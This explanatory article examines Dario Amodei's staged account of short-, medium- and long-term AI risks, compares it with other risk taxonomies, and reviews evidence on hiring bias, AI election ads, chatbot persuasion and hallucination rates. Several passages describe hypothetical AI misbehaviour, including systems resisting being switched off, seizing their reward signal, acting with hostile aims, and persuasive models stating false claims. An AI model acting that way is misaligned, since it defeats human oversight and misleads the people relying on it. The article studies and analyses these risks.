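# Short-, medium- and long-term AI risks: the staged account from bias and misinformation to loss of human agency

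## The three tiers and where they come from

The staged account sorts AI risks into three tiers that arrive one after another as AI systems become more capable. The first is bias and misinformation, the second is large-scale misuse of AI's skill in science and engineering, and the third is AI systems that act on their own and that people struggle to stop. Dario Amodei set out the account in July 2023, first at a conference and two weeks later in testimony to the United States Senate.

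Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and was earlier vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. The company builds the Claude family of AI models and says it exists to make AI safe, so Amodei is warning about a technology that his company sells. He told the Senate that Anthropic builds it because the benefits could be profound, rivals abroad would build it anyway, and the best defences against powerful AI often need powerful AI.

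### Two statements in July 2023

On 10 July 2023, at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei how much people should worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had recently left Google and begun to warn about superintelligent machines. Kahn distinguished that fear from more ordinary dangers, such as a chatbot giving someone the recipe for a deadly virus. Amodei replied with the three tiers, and Fortune published the transcript in *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

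Amodei said the short-term tier holds problems people already face, "things like bias and misinformation". The medium-term tier would begin in a couple of years, once models had improved at science, engineering and biology, and people could misuse them to do "very bad things" that they could not have done otherwise. The long-term tier begins with models that have "the key property of agency", by which he meant that they do things, through a robot or on the internet, instead of only producing text. He worried about such models "becoming too autonomous", so that people would find it hard to stop or control them. Autonomy here means an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks in the world without step-by-step human direction. He described existential risk as the extreme end of this tier, which also includes less severe harms.

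Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reported the answer that same evening as three bullet points. Amodei's tone on stage was calmer than the headline. He said nobody should "freak out" about the last tier, which was "not going to happen tomorrow", and guessed that things would go really well. He put the chance that "this will go wrong" at perhaps 10% or 20%, but didn't say which tier he meant or what going wrong would involve.

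Fifteen days later, he gave a Senate subcommittee a fuller version. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) kept the three tiers but changed the contents of each. He added privacy, copyright, factual accuracy and propaganda to the short-term tier, and expanded it to include harms that "imminently will be present" as well as existing ones. He placed the medium-term risks two to three years away and described their scale as "large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". He also added a medium-term risk that does not involve misuse, writing that rapid growth in scientific skill could shift the balance of power between nations.

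The long-term tier no longer used the word "agency" and referred instead to "autonomy" and the "ability to directly manipulate the external world". He noted that most AI systems of the time were passive and only conversed with users. He described a spectrum of control problems. At the far end was a threat to humanity as a whole, which could arise only "without appropriate safeguards". He added that highly autonomous systems could also be misused or "simply make catastrophic mistakes". Misuse therefore appears in both the middle and last tiers, and a machine with hostile aims is only one of several dangers in the last.

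Neither statement gives a date for the long-term tier, but Amodei offered a rough estimate under questioning, according to the hearing record in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He thought the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, but perhaps not "a whole lot more than that". Asked about AutoGPT, a program that uses an ordinary chatbot to take actions on the internet, he said such systems were not yet very effective but might be an early sign of the long-term risks.

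### Fortune's rewording

Most of the vivid language now attached to the last tier comes from a Fortune reporter, not from Amodei. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026), which Fortune first ran in another version on 17 November 2025, retold the three tiers in covering Amodei's interview that month on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Rogelberg wrote that AI would eventually endanger humanity's survival by "removing human agency", and that it might grow "too autonomous" and begin "locking humans out of systems". She put none of this wording in quotation marks.

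"Too autonomous" goes back to Amodei's 2023 answer. "Agency" does too, but Amodei spoke of it as something models gain, while Fortune wrote of it as something people lose. Either could happen without the other. A model could gain a great deal of agency while people kept the power to switch it off, and people could stop deciding what happens to them without any AI seizing control.

The phrase about locking humans out appears in neither of his July 2023 statements. It may come from a colleague, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Graham imagines an AI that builds a business for its owner, who then wakes up to find that "it's also locked you out of the company". The resemblance is only suggestive, since Graham was talking about one owner and one firm rather than humans and systems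 in general.

Fortune also changed the middle tier, though less noticeably. Rogelberg wrote that the technology itself "will generate harmful information", whereas Amodei had described people using it to do harm. The summary also left out the two-to-three-year forecast. In the interview that prompted the story, at least as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports it, Amodei named economic impacts, misuse and "losing control of the model" without placing them in any order in time.

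### The growth that drives the sequence

The tiers follow one another because Amodei expects AI systems to keep getting more capable, and quickly. He had held this view for years. He told Kahn that his group left OpenAI because it was convinced that models improve almost without end as developers give them more computing power, and that scale alone does not give a model its values. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) had conceded that such expectations can sound grandiose, since almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong.

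Amodei told the senators that the pace of progress was the single most important thing to understand about AI. He also made the bolder claim that this progress is predictable, and offered a rough way to measure it by multiplying the number of chips a developer uses to train a system, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the algorithms, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of computation. He said, without citing a source, that the number of chips grows two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubles every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles each year.

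He wrote that these compound to a "staggering rate of progress" but did not multiply them out. Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, each year, so chip speed contributes a factor of between 1.4 and 2 a year.

| | Slowest case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | × 2 | × 5 |
| Speed of each chip, per year | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | × 2 | × 2 |
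| All three together, per year | × 5.7 | × 20 |
| All three together, over two years | × 32 | × 400 |
| All three together, over three years | × 181 | × 8,000 |

Over the two to three years of the medium-term forecast, then, the product grows between about 30-fold and 8,000-fold. This range is too wide to be much use for estimating the size of the growth, but it matters less for dates. The fastest case reaches 8,000-fold growth in three years, and the slowest in a little over five. If we knew how much growth a given danger required, we could use even these rough figures to predict its arrival to within a few years.

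But nobody knew how much growth a given danger required, and the calculation could not show it. The product counts what goes into training. Amodei wrote that it roughly measures a system's "power or intelligence", but an 8,000-fold rise in inputs cannot mean an 8,000-fold rise in ability in any ordinary sense, since no exam score or success rate could climb that far. A smoothly rising total also doesn't show which skills will appear when. Amodei's own example was that people in 2021 thought the idea of an AI telling a good joke was absurd, yet by 2023 chatbots did it frequently. Nobody could have predicted that particular skill from the growth figures in 2021, and the figures alone are not enough to predict that AI will be able to help with a virus.

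To argue that growth would lead to danger, Amodei needed separate evidence about a particular skill. For the medium-term tier, he offered a biology study that Anthropic had run with outside biosecurity experts. Even a dangerous skill does harm only if someone wants to use it, can get the materials and meets no effective safeguard. Amodei included the last condition in his forecast, which applies "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He predicted an ability, not an attack, for 2025 or 2026, so neither a year without an attack nor an attack with home-made tools would show whether he was right. He also admitted that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy" and that developers could not easily discover everything a system could do without first releasing it widely.

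The expected growth also shaped his advice to governments. On stage in Utah, he said he had been telling them not to regulate what was happening then, but to work out where AI would be in two years, because robust regulation takes about that long to put in place.

### Five claims in one account

The staged account sounds like a single thesis, but it contains at least five, and someone can accept some of them and reject the rest:

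1. AI risks fall into three groups.
2. The groups arrive in a fixed order, on rough dates.
3. Rising AI capability is what brings each group about.
4. Policymakers should give most attention to the middle group.
5. Work on the nearer risks is practice for the later ones.

The grouping is the easiest part of the account to accept, though the tiers overlap. Propaganda is in the short-term tier but is plainly a kind of misuse, which is also listed in the long-term tier.

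Amodei was most certain about the timing of the medium-term risks. He told the senators that for biological risks he would "really target 2025, 2026", with some chance of 2024, and he placed the risk of AI systems copying themselves at "some unspecified period after that". Yoshua Bengio, another witness and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a very similar sequence, from discrimination through disinformation to loss of control, in which people can no longer stop, correct or replace an AI system. But he was less specific about timing, saying only that it might take a few years or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict".

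In Amodei's account, the tiers share a cause but do not cause one another. More capable models know more science, which makes misuse more dangerous, and they act more independently, which makes them harder to control. On this account, removing all bias from a chatbot would not reduce the later risks of biological weapons or a machine takeover. Other writers do argue that today's harms accumulate into catastrophe, but that is a different theory, and evidence for or against it does not settle whether Amodei is right.

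Amodei gave the middle tier priority because he saw an "alarming combination of imminence and severity" in biological misuse. He needed this further reason because the order in which the risks are expected to arrive does not by itself establish which ones deserve attention.

The idea of practice is a separate claim, about how institutions learn. Amodei wrote that long-term risks are so abstract and distant that policymakers may do best to approach them indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". At the hearing he suggested that misinformation, biological risk and self-copying can each have their own test, and that a government that begins by testing for one thing can in time test for many. A sceptic could accept every date in the forecast and still doubt this, because a test for whether a model will explain a pathogen may reveal little about whether it would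 resist being switched off.

Amodei himself left effects on employment out of the scheme. He wrote in the testimony that they "don't fit neatly in one bucket" and probably take a different form in each period. By the time of the *60 Minutes* interview, economic impact headed his list of worries, and he told CBS News that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In January 2026 he published a long essay that sorts AI's dangers by kind instead of by date. Quartz counted five categories in it, including autonomy, misuse by individuals, misuse by states and economic disruption.

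## What "short", "medium" and "long term" measure

Amodei's tiers are named for periods of time. Researchers had been sorting AI concerns into near-term and long-term ones for years before 2023, and they usually meant more than timing by those terms.

### The older two-way split

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter on making AI beneficial. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research agenda behind the letter in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The short-term half covers unemployment, inequality, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars. The long-term half covers systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks. "Long-term" therefore already referred to a level of ability, and they gave no date for reaching it. They argued only that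 the chance of building such systems was not negligible, and that this justifies some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

Both halves contain the same four technical problems: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification matches what people want, keeping attackers out, and keeping control once the system is running. A robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of picking up as much dirt as possible will tip the dirt out and pick it up again. A far more capable system with a badly chosen goal might take over the signal that rewards it. Control also gets harder as systems become more capable. A self-driving car needs a safe way to hand the wheel back to a person, while a very capable system might try to stop people from switching it off so that it can finish its task.

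This continuity gives some support to Amodei's later idea that work on nearer risks is practice for later ones. But Russell and colleagues found a problem with no near-term counterpart. A system that rewrites itself would have to prove that its successor is safe, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about another system as powerful as itself.

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the two camps that had formed. "Presentists" want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" want it on AI that could transform the world. Baum traced the futurists back to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow,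 practical systems, and some worried that more ambitious work would damage their respectability. The argument revived in the 2010s, as deep learning brought rapid progress and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people.

Some futurists wanted to build a general intelligence. Others started from the ethical principle that every life counts equally, which means future lives count too, and there may be far more of them than there are people alive now. On this view, a machine that could end humanity deserves attention even if nobody builds it for centuries, so "long-term" refers to how long the effects would last. Baum noted the irony that the same principle leads other people to put racial bias in today's systems first.

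The two camps were often hostile to each other. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could shape long-term outcomes, and that people working on those problems could use the other camp's forecasting. But even they defined the two groups of challenges by different criteria, describing short-term ones by time, as "immediate or imminent", and longer-term ones by confidence, as "less certain".

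### Four dimensions in one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart. They found that writers were using them for four different things:

- **Capability:** whether the concern is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impact:** whether it is about immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or are speculating about it.
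- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat capability and impact as two meanings of "term", and certainty and extremity as reasons people have for choosing one problem over another. All four are matters of degree, and they tend to go together, since anyone who cares most about extreme harms will probably have to accept some speculation. That may be why two labels seemed enough.

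Their example of the resulting confusion is a 2016 exchange. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind the 2015 agenda, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Etzioni was talking about when it might arrive, so even a perfect survey could not have settled whether Bostrom was right about how bad it could be.

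Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important it was to work on the danger now, and whether such work could achieve anything. Dates do matter to the second question, because if superhuman AI is fifty years away, researchers today may be studying the wrong kind of machine. But to conclude that their work can't achieve anything, we would also need to know what early research can accomplish, and a survey of predicted arrival dates doesn't tell us that.

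An AI capability can also arrive some time before its impact. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI's share of all new software code could reach 90% before the end of the year. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, this was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was still about 20% to 40% in January 2026. The capability had arrived roughly on schedule, before most of its impact. Amodei drew the same distinction in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay he published that month, where he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away in a technical sense, while many of its consequences for society could take a few years longer.

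### The tiers on all four dimensions

The table places Amodei's 2023 tiers on the four dimensions and adds a row for the one that does most of the sorting.

| | Short-term tier | Medium-term tier | Long-term tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Systems of 2023 | Much better at science and engineering, especially biology | Able to act in the world on their own |
| Impact | Present or imminent | Possible two to three years after 2023 | No date |
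| Certainty | Mostly visible already | A forecast with some early test results behind it | Speculative |
| Extremity | Mixed | Large-scale destruction | From mistakes and misuse up to human extinction |
| What does the sorting | Impact | Extremity, together with scientific skill | Capability, in the form of autonomy |

The short-term tier groups risks by timing. It includes copyright disputes and propaganda, which have little in common except that people faced both in 2023 or were about to. Medium-term risks involve misuse, but so does propaganda, so the scale of the destruction and the skill behind it must distinguish this tier. The long-term tier covers dangers from systems that act on their own. Scale can't define it because those dangers range from machine error to extinction.

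Each tier has its own test, so a risk can fit two tiers or none. For example, an autonomous system that helped a terrorist build a weapon would fit both the medium-term and long-term tiers.

The short-term tier is dated by harm that people can already see, while the medium-term tier is dated by when an ability arrives. The harm from that ability could come later. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible.

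Capability also doesn't increase along a single scale. Knowing a great deal of biology and carrying out a long task without supervision are different skills, and nothing in the definitions requires AI to acquire the first before the second. Amodei expected that order, but only evidence about real systems can show whether he was right.

### Four hard cases

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were most likely to overlook **lasting inequality** from present systems, because the usual labels pair today's AI with today's harm. Baum mentions a complaint that biased software for assessing criminals leads to harsher prison sentences for African-Americans. A longer sentence can cost someone years of earnings and make it harder to find work afterwards, which may also leave their children poorer. Some of the harm from present software could therefore last for decades.

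Baum thought such cases might have little long-term effect compared with a future AI that transforms the world. By contrast, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, a piece from the University of Cambridge, argues that bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. This is a disagreement about facts, and calling bias "short-term" makes it sound settled. Whether such harms could add up to a catastrophe, an idea known as accumulative risk, is a separate question.

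The placement of **job loss** has varied more than that of any other concern. Russell and colleagues put it in their short-term half, and Amodei left it out of his tiers. His account of farming in the 2026 essay helps explain why it is so hard to place. Better ploughs made each farmer more productive, and wages rose. Even when machines do 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. Employment in an occupation falls steeply only when machines do almost all the work.

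Rising capability can therefore help workers for a long time before it hurts them, and a scheme that gives each harm one starting date doesn't represent this well. Amodei expects AI to pass through these stages faster than farm machinery did, and in many occupations at once, so that people who lose one kind of work can't easily move to another. Some critics replied that he wrongly assumed the amount of work is fixed. He agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs.

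**Seizure of power** by a government or a company is even harder to place. If the AI does exactly what its owner wants, nobody has lost control of it in the sense that defines the long-term tier, but most people could still lose any say over their own lives. Amodei describes drone armies and mass surveillance that a handful of people could run without the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

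This risk is extreme enough for the long-term tier, since he thinks it could end in a global dictatorship. It is also misuse, which suggests the medium-term tier, and part of it has begun, since China already uses AI for surveillance. The closest concern in his 2023 testimony is a medium-term one about the balance of power between nations, which doesn't cover what a government might do to its own citizens. He now writes that people should worry about this kind of misuse "likely substantially more" than about destruction by individuals and small groups. His emphasis has changed since 2023, when the misuse he most wanted governments to prepare for was biological.

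**Propaganda** was in the short-term tier in 2023 and is one of the tools for seizing power in the 2026 essay. In the later, much stronger version, Amodei imagines an AI agent that gets to know someone over several years and uses what it learns to shape all of that person's opinions. A leader could use such agents to keep a population loyal. He sees an early sign of this in the psychological influence that chatbots already have on some people. Propaganda of this kind requires a very different system than a fake news article does.

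Job loss and propaganda suggest a looser reading of the staged account, in which one kind of harm can pass through the tiers as AI improves. This reading fits the cases better, but it loses the neat assignment of each harm to one period.

### Sorting by cause

The main alternative is to ask what brings a harm about. Amodei took this route in 2026 with a thought experiment. Suppose that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears, all of them far more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to work much faster than everyone else. What should a national security adviser worry about? Amodei gives five answers:

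1. **Autonomy risks:** the country has hostile aims of its own and could overpower everyone else.
2. **Misuse for destruction:** the country follows instructions, and terrorists or other small groups use some of its people to do far more damage than they could alone.
3. **Misuse for seizing power:** a dictator or a company controls the country and uses it to dominate the world.
4. **Economic disruption:** the country is peaceful but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands.
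5. **Indirect effects:** the country's inventions change the world so quickly that some of the changes are destabilising.

The country stands for a large number of copies of a very capable AI. Amodei orders the list by elimination, not by date. If the AI has no hostile aims, terrorists can still use it, and if nobody uses it for violence, it can still put people out of work. In 2023 he asked which dangers would appear as capability rose, whereas in 2026 he fixed capability at one very high level and asked who or what could do harm with it.

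The long-term tier obscures differences among the ways people could lose the power to decide what happens to them. An AI could overpower them, a government could do so with AI's help, or a few very rich people could ignore everyone else's wishes because they no longer need their labour. Amodei discusses each under a different heading. Under indirect effects, he adds a gentler possibility, in which people let an AI tell them what to do and say at every moment and live well but without freedom. A method for making AI obedient would help with a hostile AI, but might make things worse if the government is the problem.

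Sorting risks by cause also shows which actors to watch. Amodei points out that an actor must overcome everyone else to seize power, so the strongest actors are the most dangerous. Destruction can be much easier to cause than to prevent, and in that case the main worry is the many weak actors.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) sorts AI risks into three categories. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the evidence, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl led under a mandate from the countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the categories as malicious use, where someone means to cause harm with AI; malfunctions, where a system fails or works outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, which are wider harms to society. The systemic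 risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to decide for themselves.

These categories don't match the tiers. Scams and biological weapons are both malicious use, although Amodei would have placed them years apart. Misinformation, which he treated as one short-term problem, is split into lies that people spread on purpose and errors that a chatbot makes by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both unreliable systems and loss of control under malfunctions. This makes sense to an engineer, since in both cases the system isn't doing what its makers intended, but the two differ greatly in severity and in how much anyone knows about them.

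Neither scheme covers what pushed the last person in the chain to act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the common division into accidents and misuse leaves this out, and added a third category, structure, for the incentives and pressures that surround a technology. They cite an old and disputed explanation of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways may have made the war more likely even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

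Their AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

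Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest a rough test for a structural risk, which is to ask whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person had behaved differently. Often it would not, because someone else under the same pressure would have done much the same. Anthropic reasons similarly when it argues that rivals would build powerful AI anyway. Structural pressures can also weaken protection against misuse. Amodei writes that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, so a competitor could save money by omitting them.

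Structural risks are hard to separate from other risks. The Uber crash was an accident but also had structural causes, and incentives play some part in almost any harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Whittlestone's help, concedes that a separate class of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. It may be more useful to ask what structural causes every risk has than to classify some risks as structural.

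The next table compares the four schemes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss every case, so the last column applies their definitions.

| Risk | Tier in 2023 | Category in Amodei's 2026 essay | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk | Accident, misuse or structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Short-term | None | No heading of its own | Accident |
| Factual errors by a chatbot | Short-term | None | Malfunction | Accident |
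| Propaganda | Short-term | Misuse for seizing power | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Biological attack | Medium-term | Misuse for destruction | Malicious use | Misuse |
| AI that people cannot stop | Long-term | Autonomy | Malfunction | Accident |
| Mass job loss | None | Economic disruption | Systemic risk | Structure |
| A government seizing power with AI | Partly medium-term | Misuse for seizing power | No heading of its own | Misuse |

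### What the dates add

Amodei's 2026 essay has no category for biased decisions, although bias was the first example he gave on stage in 2023. The essay omits bias because he considers only the risks of a very powerful future AI. Sorting risks by cause can include bias, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do when they mention biased algorithms as an accident risk. The staged account has faults, but it covers both present and future harms.

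Dates also help with planning. Researchers at the University of Cambridge describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can't easily predict a technology's effects before it is well developed, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. They propose studying the impacts that current research might have 5 to 15 years ahead, because that range leaves time to act but is close enough to say something definite.

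Amodei's medium-term tier follows similar reasoning, since he told governments to prepare for the AI that would exist in two years. But his "medium term" is much shorter than theirs, and shorter than the 5 to 10 years Prunkl and Whittlestone give as an example. Someone who hears only the label could easily plan for the wrong decade. A list of causes wouldn't help either, because it gives a government no reason to address one before another.

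A dated forecast can also turn out to be wrong. Amodei told the Senate to expect serious biological risk in 2025 or 2026, and people can now compare that with what AI systems can do. The heading "misuse for destruction" is useful, but no event could prove it wrong.

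## Bias and misinformation: the short-term tier

Amodei didn't have to forecast most of the short-term tier, because people were already complaining about biased and inaccurate AI systems in 2023. Researchers have since had more than three years to measure the harm.

### Measuring bias

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats people from different groups. Suppose a company uses a screening tool to decide which job applicants to interview. The tool passes 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 42 of every 100 from another, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would need further review.

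The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. Applicants in the second group may have less experience on average, or the tool may be marking them down for something unrelated to the job. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can compare pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. Economists first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to 14 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

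Researchers gave each model a real entry-level job posting and one invented candidate, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs in which one candidate had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. An earlier field experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points among human recruiters.

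None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. The pattern was similar for gender, with the 2023 model favouring men by 1.92 points and ten of the twelve later models tested favouring women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues consider bias in either direction unacceptable.

A gap of 2 points is larger in relative terms when fewer people get through. If a tool passes 60% of one group and 57.9% of the other, the ratio is about 0.96, well above 0.8. If it passes only 10% and 7.9%, the ratio falls to 0.79. In the original study of human employers, the gap was only about 3 points, but White names received 50% more callbacks because employers called back so few applicants of either race.

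The reversal may not hold more widely. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, used the same short instruction throughout, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newest models. Employers write their own instructions, and the wording can matter a great deal. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six models that anyone can download, using job advertisements with varied wording. Advertisements that stressed ambition and independence lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference), the effect was about 0.3 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-White candidates.

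These results may be compatible with those of the first audit. The effect in the second set of tests came mainly from an explicit label giving the candidate's group, whereas Gao and colleagues gave the models only a name. A model could react to a stated race but not to a name that hints at one. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes the general problem in its subtitle, "Instrument Effects Rival Demographic Bias", meaning that the choice of test can affect the results about as much as the bias it is supposed to detect.

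Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. Nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use its screening software. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another company, but that helps less if both companies use the same tool.

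### Making misinformation and getting people to see it

Misinformation does political harm only if someone produces it, it reaches people, and it changes what they think or do. Most of the early alarm about AI concerned production, which AI makes much cheaper.

In January 2024, at the start of a year with elections in many countries, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Many people expected far more AI-generated deception of this kind by the US election in November.

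The expected wave of AI misinformation in the 2024 elections mostly didn't come. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in December 2024 that AI-made content had been less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's major elections. Fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, so this isn't a full count. But Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan came to a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found that about half of the deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

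The US midterms of November 2026 were very different, at least in the volume of AI-generated ads. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) appeared in early October. Ten days later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

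This money paid for the second step, getting people to see the ads. The amount doesn't measure misinformation, since an AI-made ad can be truthful. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. Viewers often had no way to know which they were watching. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Ridout and Franz blame a patchwork of state laws, and no federal rule covers disclosure.

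Nobody yet knows how the ads affected the vote. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral impact remained to be seen. The Republicans, who used AI ads most, lost the midterms, but this is weak evidence of the ads' effect, because the war with Iran was unpopular and the party might have done even worse without them.

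### Changing minds

Experiments can isolate the third step, because researchers make sure that people see the message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest so far, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three studies with almost 77,000 UK adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

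The more persuasive models moved opinion by around 10 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information so it could tailor its arguments to each person added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Telling the model to provide lots of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. With this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

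Many of the extra facts were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This happens even when nobody has asked the model to lie.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) goes beyond survey opinions and reports sizable effects on behaviour, including whether people signed real petitions. It is harder to know whether these effects would occur outside an experiment, where people aren't paid to listen to a chatbot's political arguments.

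*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives the best evidence on covert AI persuasion. For eight weeks, an AI covertly tried to change people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose the topic partly because it could come up naturally in many conversations. They estimated that the covert campaign would have shifted votes on the proposal by 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. They estimated a shift of 21 points from a single open conversation on the subject in a survey experiment.

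The gap between 1 and 21 points suggests that getting someone to engage with an argument is a large part of the difficulty. If one voter in a hundred had the open conversation, and it worked as well as in the experiment, the total vote would move by only about 0.2 points. But the covert result's margin of error runs up to 3.7 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to decide many close elections.

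### Errors that nobody intends

In his Senate testimony, Amodei included factual accuracy in the short-term tier. Models still make things up, some much more often than others. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience, which calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

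Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). In late October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

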